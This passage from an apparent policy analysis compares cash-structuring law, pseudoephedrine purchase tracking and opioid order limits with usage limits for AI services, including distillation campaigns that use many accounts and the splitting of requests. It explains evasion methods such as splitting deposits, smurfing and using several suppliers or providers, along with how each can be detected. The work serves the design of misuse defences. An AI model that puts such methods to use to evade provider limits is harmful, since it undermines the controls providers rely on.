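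Anthropic also has a financial and political interest in the dispute. It says distillation lets rivals copy its models at a fraction of the cost, and it was preparing to go public when it released the September report. It supports US controls on chip exports and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. In its June letter, it asked Congress to close loopholes that give Chinese labs access to chips and to penalise labs that distil American models. Fortune (2026) compared the February accusation with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle claims that it had trained on pirated books, a comparison that may affect how much sympathy the company deserves but has no bearing on whether the accounts existed.

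The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained on LinkedIn that the report on the espionage case contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others look for the same attacker. Klein replied in the CyberScoop interview that Anthropic had shared them privately. The September report lists domains and a network address for the dating-app operation, which outsiders can check, but has no comparable list for the distillation campaigns.

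Whether a set of accounts worked together matters more for judging usage limits than whether Alibaba or someone else ran them. The averages in the table would still hold if Anthropic named the wrong lab, but they would change if it grouped unrelated accounts or missed some that belonged to the campaign. Anthropic has an interest in showing that the campaigns were large, but no obvious interest in making use per account look low, and the low Moonshot average is the figure that most weakens the case for per-account limits.

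The bias towards detected cases is harder to correct for, because Anthropic could report Moonshot's low-usage accounts only after finding a way to connect them.

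## Cash reporting rules and the offence of structuring

Banks in the United States have had a fixed, public threshold for reporting cash transactions since 1972. Anyone can look up the number, so the first premise of the argument against static thresholds holds here. Lawmakers have had more than fifty years to respond to people who split their deposits to stay under it.

### How the rule grew

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require reports on cash transactions but did not name an amount. The Treasury chose $10,000. A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than that in cash, and casinos and money services businesses, such as money transmitters, now have the same duty. The report gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database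 police and prosecutors can search. Filing a report is routine and does not mean that the customer is suspected of wrongdoing.

A limit on single transactions is easy to evade by splitting one transaction into two. Drug-money launderers did this, and in several appeal circuits it was not a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Congress responded in October 1986 by creating an offence, 31 U.S.C. 5324. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to structure a transaction with one or more financial institutions to evade the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

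In 1987, the Treasury introduced an aggregation rule, which the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) describes. If a bank knows that several cash transactions are by or for the same person, and they total more than $10,000 in or out in one business day, it must treat them as one transaction. The rule covers all the bank's branches and cash machines. It made the person the unit of account and the business day the window.

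In 1992 Congress added a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report. A bank files one when a customer's behaviour suggests a crime, and one of the listed reasons is cash that seems to have been split to stay under $10,000. These reports depend on staff and software recognising a pattern, so they can cover behaviour that never passes the limit.

### Following $27,000 through the layers

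Suppose a customer has $27,000 in cash and would prefer that no report mention it.

| What the customer does | Most that one bank can add up in a day | Cash report | Other ways to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays it all in at once | $27,000 | Yes | None needed |
| Pays $9,000 into each of three branches of one bank on one day | $27,000 | Yes, if the bank connects the deposits | Suspicious activity report |
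| Sends three friends, who each pay $9,000 into the customer's account on one day | $27,000 | Yes, because the money is for one person | Suspicious activity report |
| Pays in $9,000 on each of three days at one bank | $9,000 | No | Suspicious activity report |
| Pays $9,000 into each of three banks on one day | $9,000 | No | Comparison of the banks' records |

Every row except the first describes a crime if the customer's purpose was to avoid the report. The offence covers deposits made over any period, so a customer who spaces them out avoids the daily count but can still be convicted. Using three banks is harder to detect because each bank sees one unremarkable deposit and may have no reason to report it. An investigator who already suspects the customer can get the records from all three banks, but the daily count would not prompt anyone to look for them.

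Buying cashier's cheques, which a bank draws on its own funds, would leave more of a record. When someone buys them with $3,000 or more in cash, the bank must confirm that the buyer has an account or check their identification, and it must give the Treasury its record of the purchase on request.

The aggregation rule also works only when the bank knows who is bringing in the cash, who may not be the account holder. GAO found that some banks record this person for every transaction and others start at amounts such as $500, while three large banks did not do so for transactions below $10,000. A courier making two deposits of $6,000 for different businesses could therefore trigger a report at one bank and go unnoticed at another.

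### Ratzlaf and the question of intent

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) involved a man who used the three-banks method on a larger scale. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino, which gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought $9,500 cheques from different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt.

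Ratzlaf needed eight cheques for that sum. In the earlier model of splitting, where a job needs a certain number of account-days, this equals eight bank-days. He got them by using more banks instead of more days. At some banks he and his wife asked for two cheques, learned that the bank would have to file a report, and cancelled. He later gave three other people cash to buy more cheques for him.

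Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports, but said he hadn't known this was illegal. The penalty clause at the time applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law, and the Court agreed with him by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". She gave the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to lower her risk of a tax audit. Other people might split deposits for fear that a report will attract burglars, or to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The government did not claim that Ratzlaf's own cash came from a crime.

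Justice Blackmun replied for the minority that anyone convicted of structuring already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions and has deliberately kept information from the government. He didn't think such conduct was innocent enough to require proof that the person also knew that structuring was illegal.

Within nine months, Congress changed the law to match Blackmun's view. The decision had forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases, because investigators had rarely collected evidence of what a defendant knew about the law, and people already convicted had begun to challenge the verdicts. Since 23 September 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report.

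The offence still requires intent, but only an intent to avoid the report. Ginsburg's shopkeeper is guilty under the amended law even if she earned the money honestly and pays all her taxes. She would not be guilty if she made the same two deposits because her insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash at a time, but a bank can't tell from the deposits which reason she had.

### What the seizures found

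The government can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, a court action against the property that needs no criminal conviction. An agent needs a warrant based on probable cause to seize the money, and the government must then show that the money was more likely than not structured in order to keep it. From October 2011 to September 2015, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized $130.6 million this way in cases based mainly on structuring. By the end of that period, the Treasury had kept $57.5 million and returned $43.7 million.

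The agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), later checked whether the seizures had taken money from criminals. Its report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), examined a random sample of 301 investigations from the first three of those years. In 278 of them, the files had enough information to judge where the money came from. TIGTA found no evidence in 252 of those 278 cases (91%) that the money came from crime or was involved in any crime other than structuring. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government had kept $17.1 million.

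Investigators chose their targets mostly by the pattern of transactions. TIGTA read warrant applications or similar documents from 235 cases, and 89% of them listed transactions of between $9,000 and $10,000. But 29% also listed transactions above $10,000, which somebody trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to make. In 37%, the bank had already added up same-day transactions and filed the report, usually without the customer knowing. Only six of the documents included an interview with the owner before the seizure.

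The pattern looks like a better detector in light of the later interviews than it does from the 91% figure alone. Of 229 owners whose interviews TIGTA reviewed, 141 knew that a large cash transaction required some kind of form and admitted keeping their transactions below $10,000. By that measure, the IRS was right about structuring in at least 62% of cases. Counting tax violations, it was right about some other crime in 47 of 278 cases, or 17%. A flag can therefore have an acceptable error rate for evasion of the reporting rule but a poor one for the harm the rule exists to prevent.

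Both percentages have problems. Agents told owners about rights such as the right to remain silent in only five of the 229 interviews, and many owners didn't yet know that the government had taken their money, so some admissions may have been careless. Finding no evidence of another crime also doesn't establish that there was none. Only five of the 301 cases showed any sign of a civil tax examination, although 39 of the interviewed owners said they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government. The sample also contains only cases that the IRS thought worth a seizure, so the results may not hold for every customer whom a bank reports.

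In 54 interviews, the owner gave what TIGTA considered a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could carry. In 43 of those cases, TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanation. Hardly any owners contested a seizure through to a judgment. One owner in the sample did, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

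### Limits on later seizures

In October 2014, before the review, the IRS said it would no longer seize legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The Department of Justice announced in March 2015 that it would concentrate on people who structure to hide significant crimes. IRS investigations with civil seizures based mainly on structuring had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they dropped to 22 in 2015. The IRS also sent about 1,861 letters to people whose money it might have taken, inviting them to ask for it back.

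The IRS never accepted that the seizures had been improper. In Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, pointed out that the Bank Secrecy Act makes no distinction between legal and illegal sources. He was right about the text, so critics wanted to change it. Money Laundering Watch (2017) reported that members of both parties had reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to restrict IRS forfeitures where structuring was the only offence. Congress enacted a similar restriction in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, but structuring legally earned money is still a crime.

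### Twenty million reports a year

Financial institutions filed 20.9 million currency transaction reports in the 2023 fiscal year, up from 12.9 million in 2002. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search system to open or download about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023 by the end of that period. Agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023, including through copies that some agencies keep in their internal systems.

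Access is a rough measure of use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or learn what they need from a list of search results without opening a report. A low access rate isn't necessarily a failure, because the reports also serve as an archive, and nobody knows in advance whose cash deposits will matter to a later investigation. GAO's survey of agencies with direct access, to which 60% replied, suggests that 96% had used the reports over three years and 91% considered them important. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% thought they could have done so about as efficiently.

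Few cases begin with a cash report. IRS Criminal Investigation, one of the few agencies that count such cases, opened about 35 a year from 2020 to 2022.

A better argument for the limit is that avoiding the reports exposes criminals to detection by other means. Many of the law enforcement officials who spoke to GAO said this, and most said that criminals know about the reports and change their behaviour to avoid them. If a customer splits a $27,000 deposit into three of $9,000, the bank files a suspicious activity report, which investigators are more likely to read than the routine report it would have filed on the full amount. From 2019 to 2023, banks and other institutions recorded structuring more than 900,000 times a year.

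If the officials are right, the limit is useful even when nobody crosses it, because people have to behave conspicuously to avoid it. But their evidence is testimony, and the 900,000 entries include an unknown number of people like Ginsburg's shopkeeper. The limit also causes some of the suspicious behaviour that the second layer finds. Many bank representatives told GAO that some customers, uneasy about giving their details, split a large transaction on the spot, and the bank must then report them as suspicious.

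### The argument over the number

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 limit, though $10,000 in 1972 would be about $72,880 in 2023 prices. A threshold designed for unusually large sums therefore now catches the takings of grocery shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Agencies accessed reports on these businesses less often than average. Banks may exempt some regular customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that filing a report costs less and carries less legal risk than documenting an exemption.

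Banks want a higher limit. The American Bankers Association proposes at least $30,000 and complains that its members file one report for every 16 Americans each year. FinCEN's figures imply an average cost of about $3.40 per report, or about $70 million a year. Most of the bank representatives who gave GAO an estimate put the cost per report between $10 and $81. Privacy groups also favour a higher limit, because most reports describe lawful transactions and some people avoid banks so that they won't be reported.

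Law enforcement mostly disagrees. An estimated 76% of agencies thought that a higher limit would hurt their work, and 52% thought that a lower one would help. Agencies accessed 3.4% of reports above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below it, but they used more reports of $20,000 or less in total because there are so many of them. Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security also objected that a higher limit would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the limit.

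According to GAO, a limit of $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports filed in 2023. In the earlier model of accounts and days, doubling a limit lowers the minimum cost of evading it by about 29%, if each extra bank or day costs the same as before. That comparison supports the banks' position, but it leaves out the reports the agencies fear losing, which are those on honest or careless people that turn out to help an investigation.

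A bill introduced in March 2025 by Representative Barry Loudermilk would raise the limit to $30,000 and, according to congress.wiki, adjust it for inflation every five years. The Treasury under Scott Bessent has held a roundtable on modernising both kinds of report. *Streamlining CTR, SAR reporting would ease burdens, aid law enforcement*, from the trade body America's Credit Unions, supports new thresholds. It describes the Treasury's goal as reporting that remains effective for law enforcement and sustainable for institutions of every size, which is compatible with almost any threshold.

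Near the southwest border, the Treasury has instead set a much lower limit for money services businesses, using its legal power to order extra reports from businesses in a particular area. It first did so in 2025 and reissued the order that September, when the first one expired. Targeting these businesses makes some sense, because agencies accessed 9.8% of recent reports from them in 2023, compared with 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. Those reports covered transactions above $10,000, however, and reports on small ones could easily be less useful. A customer can also avoid a local limit by travelling to a business outside the area, although the structuring law covers evasion of these orders too.

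### What carries over to AI services

The aggregation rule is the easiest part for AI services to copy. It counts both the person who carries out a transaction and the person it is for, and AI services face the same distinction when a reseller sends requests for many customers. Adding up all the requests on the reseller's account would combine unrelated customers, just as adding up all of a courier's deposits would combine the courier's clients. Investigators told GAO that large combined reports can merge unrelated people and make the money harder to trace, and one bank described reports with more than 750 parties. The user IDs that OpenAI and Anthropic invite businesses to send would keep a reseller's customers separate, provided the reseller sent the IDs honestly.

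A provider could also copy the second layer and look for signs of avoidance. The cash cases suggest that a customer's reaction to the limit is better evidence than a low total. In 40% of the seizure documents TIGTA reviewed, bank employees helped establish that the customer knew the rules, for example by remembering someone who took back part of a deposit to keep it under $10,000. The equivalent on an AI service would be an account that stops just after a warning while a new account continues the same work. Looking for totals just below the limit works well for cash but would work less well where the limit is secret, because users don't know what number to stay under.

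A ban on circumvention would let a provider close accounts for deliberate evasion without first proving what the evasion was for. It would also raise the same problem as Ratzlaf. Developers split long documents because a model accepts only so much text at once, and they space out requests to stay within the rate limit. A rule against splitting would therefore have to depend on purpose, and it is hard to show that someone meant to evade a limit they had never heard of. The provider could publish the limit, or tell a user about it in a warning and then act on what the user does next. Many owners in the structuring cases had reasonable explanations that nobody checked, so asking the user before closing the account would be a sensible precaution.

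Other parts of the cash reporting system depend on the law. Banks have to verify their customers, whereas a person may be able to open an AI account with only a disposable email address and a virtual card. Banks also have to report to a single database, so an investigator can search every bank's filings at once. AI companies share information about misuse voluntarily. A person who structures cash transactions risks prison, while someone who evades an AI provider's limit usually risks only losing an account that may have cost a few dollars.

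Cash is also much easier to add up. Three deposits of $9,000 make $27,000, regardless of bank or order. The requests in a distillation campaign add up in much the same way, but the few different questions in a decomposed task do not, even if the provider knows exactly who is asking.

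## Limits on medicine purchases and opioid orders

In most American states, pharmacies add up each customer's purchases of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that some people use to make methamphetamine. Unlike a bank, which adds up only the cash a customer moves through that bank in one day, pharmacies count purchases across shops and refuse any sale that would exceed the limit. The wholesalers that supply pharmacies with opioid painkillers have also used fixed limits, but each saw only its own sales and earned money on every order it let through.

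### The pseudoephedrine limits

The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 limits a customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams in 30 days. The Drug Enforcement Administration leaflet *Preventing the Retail Diversion of Pseudoephedrine* converts these limits to 36 and 91 tablets of 120 mg each. At the usual dose of two a day, 91 tablets last about six weeks, so people treating only their own colds should rarely reach the 30-day limit.

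According to DEA's *CMEA General Information*, the daily limit applies to each purchaser "regardless of the number of transactions", so paying for three boxes separately doesn't raise the limit. The shop must keep its sales to each customer within the daily limit, but the customer is legally responsible for staying within the 30-day limit. This division made sense when shops kept separate records, because only the customer knew how much they had bought across all shops.

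Shops must also keep the medicine out of customers' reach, check identification and record every sale in a logbook with the buyer's name, address and signature. Each paper logbook covered only one shop's sales, so police had to go from shop to shop to find out how much somebody had bought.

Many states therefore linked the logs electronically. Most use the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which receives the buyer's details before the sale, adds up that person's purchases in every participating state and sends the clerk a stop-sale alert if the new sale would exceed a limit. A clerk who fears violence can override the alert. From January to July 2012, the 17 states using NPLEx recorded 18.7 million purchases and 500,031 blocked attempts (about 2.6% of all attempts), according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013). Some of those blocks had causes other than the limits, such as the buyer's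 age or a previous conviction.

### Many buyers

NPLEx tracks each person's purchases across shops, but it doesn't add up purchases made by different people. Organisers responded by recruiting groups of people who each bought the legal maximum and handed it over, a practice known as smurfing. GAO found that these groups ranged from a user's relatives to large operations that sold to brokers. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100, which left enough to pay the recruit.

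The recruits correspond to the accounts in the earlier model of accounts and days. A real person with an identity card is harder to obtain than an email address, but the resale price was high enough to cover the extra cost.

Some groups also used false IDs. In 2012, police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams in nine months, or roughly one 30-day allowance of 9 grams per ID. The tracking system had blocked them once. Eight people using their own names could have bought 648 grams in that time without exceeding the federal limits, so the false IDs may have added little to the amount, but they meant that nobody's name had to appear at the maximum every month.

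Officials in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that NPLEx also made suspects harder to find, because blocking a sale stopped them from committing the offence that would have identified them. Both states had previously used systems that let people exceed the limit and then gave police their names. Because some buyers used false IDs, prosecutors also began to want eyewitnesses or surveillance in addition to the purchase records.

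### Electronic tracking and prescription rules

Oregon and Mississippi took a stricter approach and required a prescription, Oregon from July 2006 and Mississippi from July 2010. GAO compared the two approaches using police reports of lab incidents, which include discoveries of labs, dump sites, chemicals and glassware. It also interviewed officials in six states.

| State | Rule | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
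|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Tracking from 2006 | 914 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | Tracking from 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Kentucky | Tracking from June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oregon | Prescription from July 2006 | 632 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from July 2010 | 561 | 182 | 937 | 321 |
| Washington | NPLEx from October 2011 | 962 | 240 | 46 | 33 |
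| Alabama | NPLEx from January 2011 | 803 | 249 | 719 | 293 |
| All states | | 24,155 | 6,951 | 15,314 | 13,530 |

The national total of lab incidents fell by 71% between 2004 and 2007, as states and then Congress restricted sales. Officials mostly credited the restrictions, so simple limits and paper logs may have worked well at first. Incidents then more than doubled by 2010, which officials attributed to smurfing and a shift towards smaller labs. The three states that had used tracking the longest had some of the steepest increases.

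This is good evidence that tracking didn't prevent the increase, but GAO had no comparison group to show how many labs those states would have had without tracking. Incidents in Alabama nearly tripled from 2007 to 2010, before the state joined NPLEx. States with a serious problem may also have been quicker to adopt tracking.

The table shows large falls in lab incidents in the prescription states, but also in some of their neighbours. Washington had no prescription rule, and its incidents fell almost as sharply as Oregon's. Most of Oregon's decline also came before its rule took effect. Between 2009 and 2011, incidents fell by more than half in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, as they did in Mississippi. One possible reason is that federal money for cleaning up labs was unavailable from February to October 2011, which gave police less reason to report them.

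To separate the prescription rule from these other changes, GAO used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Oregon with the change in states that had no such rule:

effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (controls after − controls before)

GAO applied this method to the logarithm of the incident rate and adjusted for factors including region, demographics, distance from Mexico, police numbers and drug arrests. It estimated that the rule had reduced Oregon's rate by 97%. A second method also showed a reduction, but it fitted the earlier years too poorly to estimate the size.

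The 97% figure seems fragile. The average number of incidents was 92% lower in Oregon and 86% lower in Washington in 2007–2010 than in 2002–2006. A comparison with Washington alone, without GAO's adjustments, would attribute a reduction of about 46% to the rule. GAO also acknowledged that two other studies had reached different conclusions, which it attributed to differences in method and in the date of the data. *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* advised a group considering model legislation to wait until researchers knew what had caused the decline.

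### Later evidence from Mississippi

Mississippi is a better test because it still had many labs when its rule began, several years after the federal act. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, compared it with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other places chosen to match Mississippi before the law. Over two years, police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, compared with 3,403 in the synthetic control, which implies a reduction of 77%. When the researchers repeated the calculation for 49 other places, none differed as much from its own synthetic control.

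Tennessee, Missouri and Kentucky made up about 73% of the mixture, and GAO classes all three as tracking states. The 77% is therefore closer to an estimate of the effect of prescriptions compared with tracking than compared with no control at all.

Cunningham and colleagues found no effect on the price of methamphetamine, however. They expected a shortage to raise the price because users' demand responds little to price. They concluded that the rule had closed small labs without making the drug noticeably scarcer, and GAO likewise reported that imports kept it widely available in Oregon. Closing labs is still valuable because they cause fires and contaminate homes, but a count of labs measures only part of the harm the limits were supposed to reduce.

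Buyers could avoid Mississippi's prescription rule by crossing a state border. GAO reported more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states by people with Mississippi identification, though it couldn't tell how many were for colds. Arkansas and Alabama responded with laws that, in effect, required Mississippi residents to show a prescription there too.

### Who pays for the tracking

Mississippi's prescription rule was expensive for the companies that make the medicine. According to GAO, the number of units sold there outside Walmart, with or without a prescription, fell 74%, from about 749,000 in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the lost sales would have been to labs and others to people with colds who took something else or decided that a doctor's appointment wasn't worth the trouble, but the data can't separate the two groups.

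Manufacturers endorsed and paid for NPLEx through their trade association, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA). Tracking blocked less than 3% of attempted purchases and kept the medicine available without a prescription. When Oregon voted to end its prescription rule, CHPA (2021) welcomed the decision and called NPLEx the more consumer-friendly approach.

The manufacturers had an obvious financial reason to prefer tracking, partly because they are paid for the boxes that smurfs buy. They could still be right about the inconvenience to patients. The law fixed the limits and the software applied them to every sale, so the manufacturers had little room to weaken them. Their interest mattered more in the choice between tracking and prescriptions.

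States have favored tracking pseudoephedrine purchases over requiring prescriptions. Oregon's prescription rule ended on 1 January 2022, and Mississippi had just repealed its own when KOIN, a Portland news outlet, reported the change. The Mississippi Board of Pharmacy's *Sale or distribution of products containing limited quantities of pseudoephedrine or ephedrine* (2025) requires use of the NPLEx tracking system and allows 7.2 grams in 30 days, less than the federal limit. Chain Drug Review's *Illinois expands consumer access to PSE and strengthens support for the system* says that 38 states now mandate NPLEx.

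Voluntary funding was less durable. GAO warned in 2013 that the manufacturers might not pay forever. Mississippi has required them to pay monthly fees since October 2025, as has Illinois under *Public Act 104-0271*.

### Monthly limits on opioid orders

Wholesale distributors sell opioids to pharmacies. A 1971 federal rule, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), requires each distributor to operate a system that identifies suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA. An order can be suspicious because of its "unusual size" or "unusual frequency", or because it differs greatly from what the pharmacy normally buys.

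The rule gives no numbers, so distributors had to set their own. They commonly used a fixed monthly limit on the doses of each drug that a pharmacy could order, often based on its past purchases or those of similar pharmacies. An order that exceeded the limit was supposed to prompt a review. The pharmacy could also ask for a higher limit, for example because it had gained patients. The distributor then had to decide whether to believe a customer whose orders it wanted to fill. Where the limit depended on past purchases, a pharmacy could also raise it by ordering a little more each month.

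*Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored*, a December 2018 report by staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, examines opioid distribution in West Virginia. It describes a monitoring programme that the distributor McKesson began in 2007, with a monthly limit of 8,000 doses. That year, McKesson shipped an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day to one pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400 people. The pharmacy had no need to split its orders to get around the limit, since McKesson was supplying it with 36 times that amount.

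McKesson's later record in Colorado suggests that the failure in Kermit was not isolated. The U.S. Department of Justice said in 2017 that the company had filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado from 2008 to 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. McKesson agreed to pay $150 million to settle the federal claims, which covered several states.

Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller distributor, had software that held orders above a pharmacy's usual level. Its staff often reduced or deleted held orders to fit the limit, without telling DEA. This kept orders within the limit, but staff were doing for the pharmacy what it could have done itself by splitting its orders. DEA revoked the company's registration over oxycodone sales to eight pharmacies between 2009 and 2011, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision on 30 June 2017. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's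 *DEA's manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*, the court also agreed with DEA that an order can be suspicious for reasons beyond size, pattern and frequency.

### What each distributor could see

A pharmacy that wanted to avoid attention could use several suppliers. If four distributors each allow 8,000 doses a month, a pharmacy can buy 7,500 from each and receive 30,000 without exceeding any limit. None of the four would see an unusual order. Pharmacies also use more than one supplier for ordinary reasons, such as shortages and better prices, so having a second account is weak evidence of evasion.

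According to the committee's report, several distributors together sent 20.8 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone from 2006 to 2016 to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 3,000 people. The total was extraordinarily high even allowing for patients from elsewhere, but each distributor's share looked less unusual.

DEA could have added up those shares, because manufacturers and distributors had to report their opioid sales to its ARCOS database. But unlike NPLEx with cold medicine, DEA did not automatically stop orders when a pharmacy's total became too high. Distributors could stop an order but did not have the total. In 2018, DEA began letting them look up how many competitors had recently supplied a pharmacy, and a law passed that October required it to share more of the sales data.

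The same law created a central database to which distributors now report suspicious orders, according to a 2024 DEA presentation. The database helps when one distributor notices something that the others missed. It would not have helped with the pharmacy that bought 7,500 doses from each of four suppliers, because none of them would have had a suspicious order to report. Finding that pharmacy also requires data on unflagged sales, which are in ARCOS. DEA uses those data to look for outliers, according to the presentation.

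### The distributors' defence

Distributors had reasonable complaints about the rule. *Making the Right Call*, by the economics consultancy Analysis Group, points out that for nearly 50 years DEA gave little guidance beyond the text of the regulation. A company that reported every order above a cautious limit would have sent DEA many reports of harmless orders.

DEA's position on what to report also seemed to change. Its 2008 settlement with McKesson allowed the company to ship an order without reporting it if a detailed review found a legitimate purpose. DEA later penalised McKesson for failing to report orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency, according to *The Drug Enforcement Administration's Proposed Two-Option Format for Suspicious Order Reporting*, by the law firm Frier Levitt. The firm argues that McKesson could reasonably have read the settlement as requiring reports only of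 orders linked to diversion.

Large orders can be legitimate, too. DEA's *Civil Unrest Q&A Suspicious Order Reporting* covers pharmacies that must replace looted stock or serve the customers of a nearby pharmacy that has closed. Distributors also don't examine patients or write prescriptions, and DEA set the national quotas for how much of each opioid manufacturers could make.

A federal judge accepted some of these arguments in a suit that the city of Huntington and surrounding Cabell County brought against the three largest distributors over about 81 million doses shipped to the area in eight years. Judge David Faber ruled for the companies in July 2022 after a trial. He attributed the volume to doctors who prescribed in good faith, and held that West Virginia's public nuisance law did not cover the sale of opioids. A federal appeals court reversed that judgment in October 2025 and sent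 the case back, leaving the distributors' liability undecided.

The defence is strongest for orders near a limit, where a distributor had to guess what DEA would call unusual. It's much weaker for Kermit, where McKesson set the limit itself and exceeded it 36 times over. Better guidance would probably have improved the reviews, but a distributor that refused an order would still have lost the sale, and perhaps the pharmacy's other business, to a competitor.

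### Two tests for an AI usage flag

Whether a limit can catch split requests depends first on whether anyone sees the total across sellers. When a user splits a job among several AI providers, no provider sees that total. The total is most useful to someone who can also act on it, an advantage NPLEx had over ARCOS. Sharing signs of known misuse among AI companies is more like reporting to DEA's central database of suspicious orders, because it misses users whom no company has flagged.

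An AI equivalent of NPLEx would need a common identifier for each customer and a shared running count. It could omit the text of requests, which would make it less intrusive, but a common measure of use would be harder to agree on than grams of one drug. Like NPLEx, it would also be vulnerable to smurfing, because ten people working together could each use an ordinary amount without standing out.

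The second test is whether the party setting the limit loses money by enforcing it. This can differ between products of the same company. A business customer that pays per token brings in more revenue as its use grows, so closing its account is expensive. When subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, heavier use raises the provider's costs without raising its revenue, and the provider may be too willing to cut off the heaviest users, including honest ones.

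A provider's incentive to stop misuse also depends on who is harmed. Distillation helps a competitor, so the provider has a commercial reason to stop it even when the accounts pay their bills. Fraud mostly hurts people who are not customers, so the provider loses less by missing it, apart from legal risk and damage to its reputation. A reseller or cloud platform that earns a share of the revenue may have less reason than the model's developer to stop either.

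A company that fails this test isn't necessarily ignoring misuse, but outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence. Almost anyone who saw that McKesson made 16 reports from 1.6 million orders would have found it odd. The opioid cases suggest three things auditors could check without the provider publishing the limit itself: how often customers exceed a limit without consequences, how often staff raise a limit on request, and whether those staff answer to the sales department.

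## Public, secret and random limits

A user needs to know roughly where a limit is to stay just below it. The limits in the laws on cash reporting and cold medicine are public, while the large AI providers keep theirs secret. Economists can measure how people respond to a public limit by looking for bunching, an excess of cases just below it.

### Measuring bunching

If a limit has no effect on anyone, the number of cases should change smoothly from one side of it to the other. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, estimate how far the real numbers depart from that. They sort cases into narrow bins, set aside the bins around the limit and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many cases each of the missing bins would have held without the limit. They then calculate

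B = observed cases minus expected cases, summed over the bins just below the limit

H = expected cases minus observed cases, summed over the bins just above it

The extra cases below the limit presumably came from above it, so the researchers widen the range they set aside until H is about equal to B.

Suppose an AI service flags accounts that make more than 100 requests a day, and customers have found this out. The numbers are invented.

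| Requests per day | Expected accounts | Observed accounts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81–90 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 91–100 | 1,000 | 1,450 | +450 |
| 101–110 | 900 | 600 | −300 |
| 111–120 | 800 | 650 | −150 |
| 121–130 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

B and H are both 450. Dividing B by the expected number of accounts per request just below the limit, 1,000/10 = 100, gives an average response of 4.5 requests. That average includes accounts that didn't react. In the 101–110 bin, 600 of the expected 900 accounts stayed where they were. If two-thirds of accounts never react, those that do cut their use by an average of about 4.5/(1 − 2/3) = 13.5 requests. The upper bound is 20, because the observed numbers match the expected curve again at 120.

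The method estimates how many accounts moved but can't identify which ones, because about 1,000 of the 1,450 accounts in the 91–100 bin would have been there anyway.

### Spanish firms and tax inspectors

Spain's tax authority has a special unit for firms with annual revenue above €6 million. Firms above and below that threshold face the same tax rates and paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez examined the accounts of firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007, and found a clear excess of firms just below €6 million.

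Firms reduced their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%. Those that reacted cut it by between €276,000 and €520,000. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the expected number of firms still reported revenue just above the threshold, so most firms in that range either accepted the closer inspection or couldn't easily avoid it.

The response was largest in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as metal manufacturing, where the average cut was between €110,000 and €150,000, compared with €60,000 to €70,000 for retailers, restaurants and hotels. Sales to businesses leave invoices that a skilled auditor can check against the buyer's records, so the unit posed a greater risk to these firms. Firms did not bunch below another revenue limit, under which companies paid a tax rate five percentage points lower.

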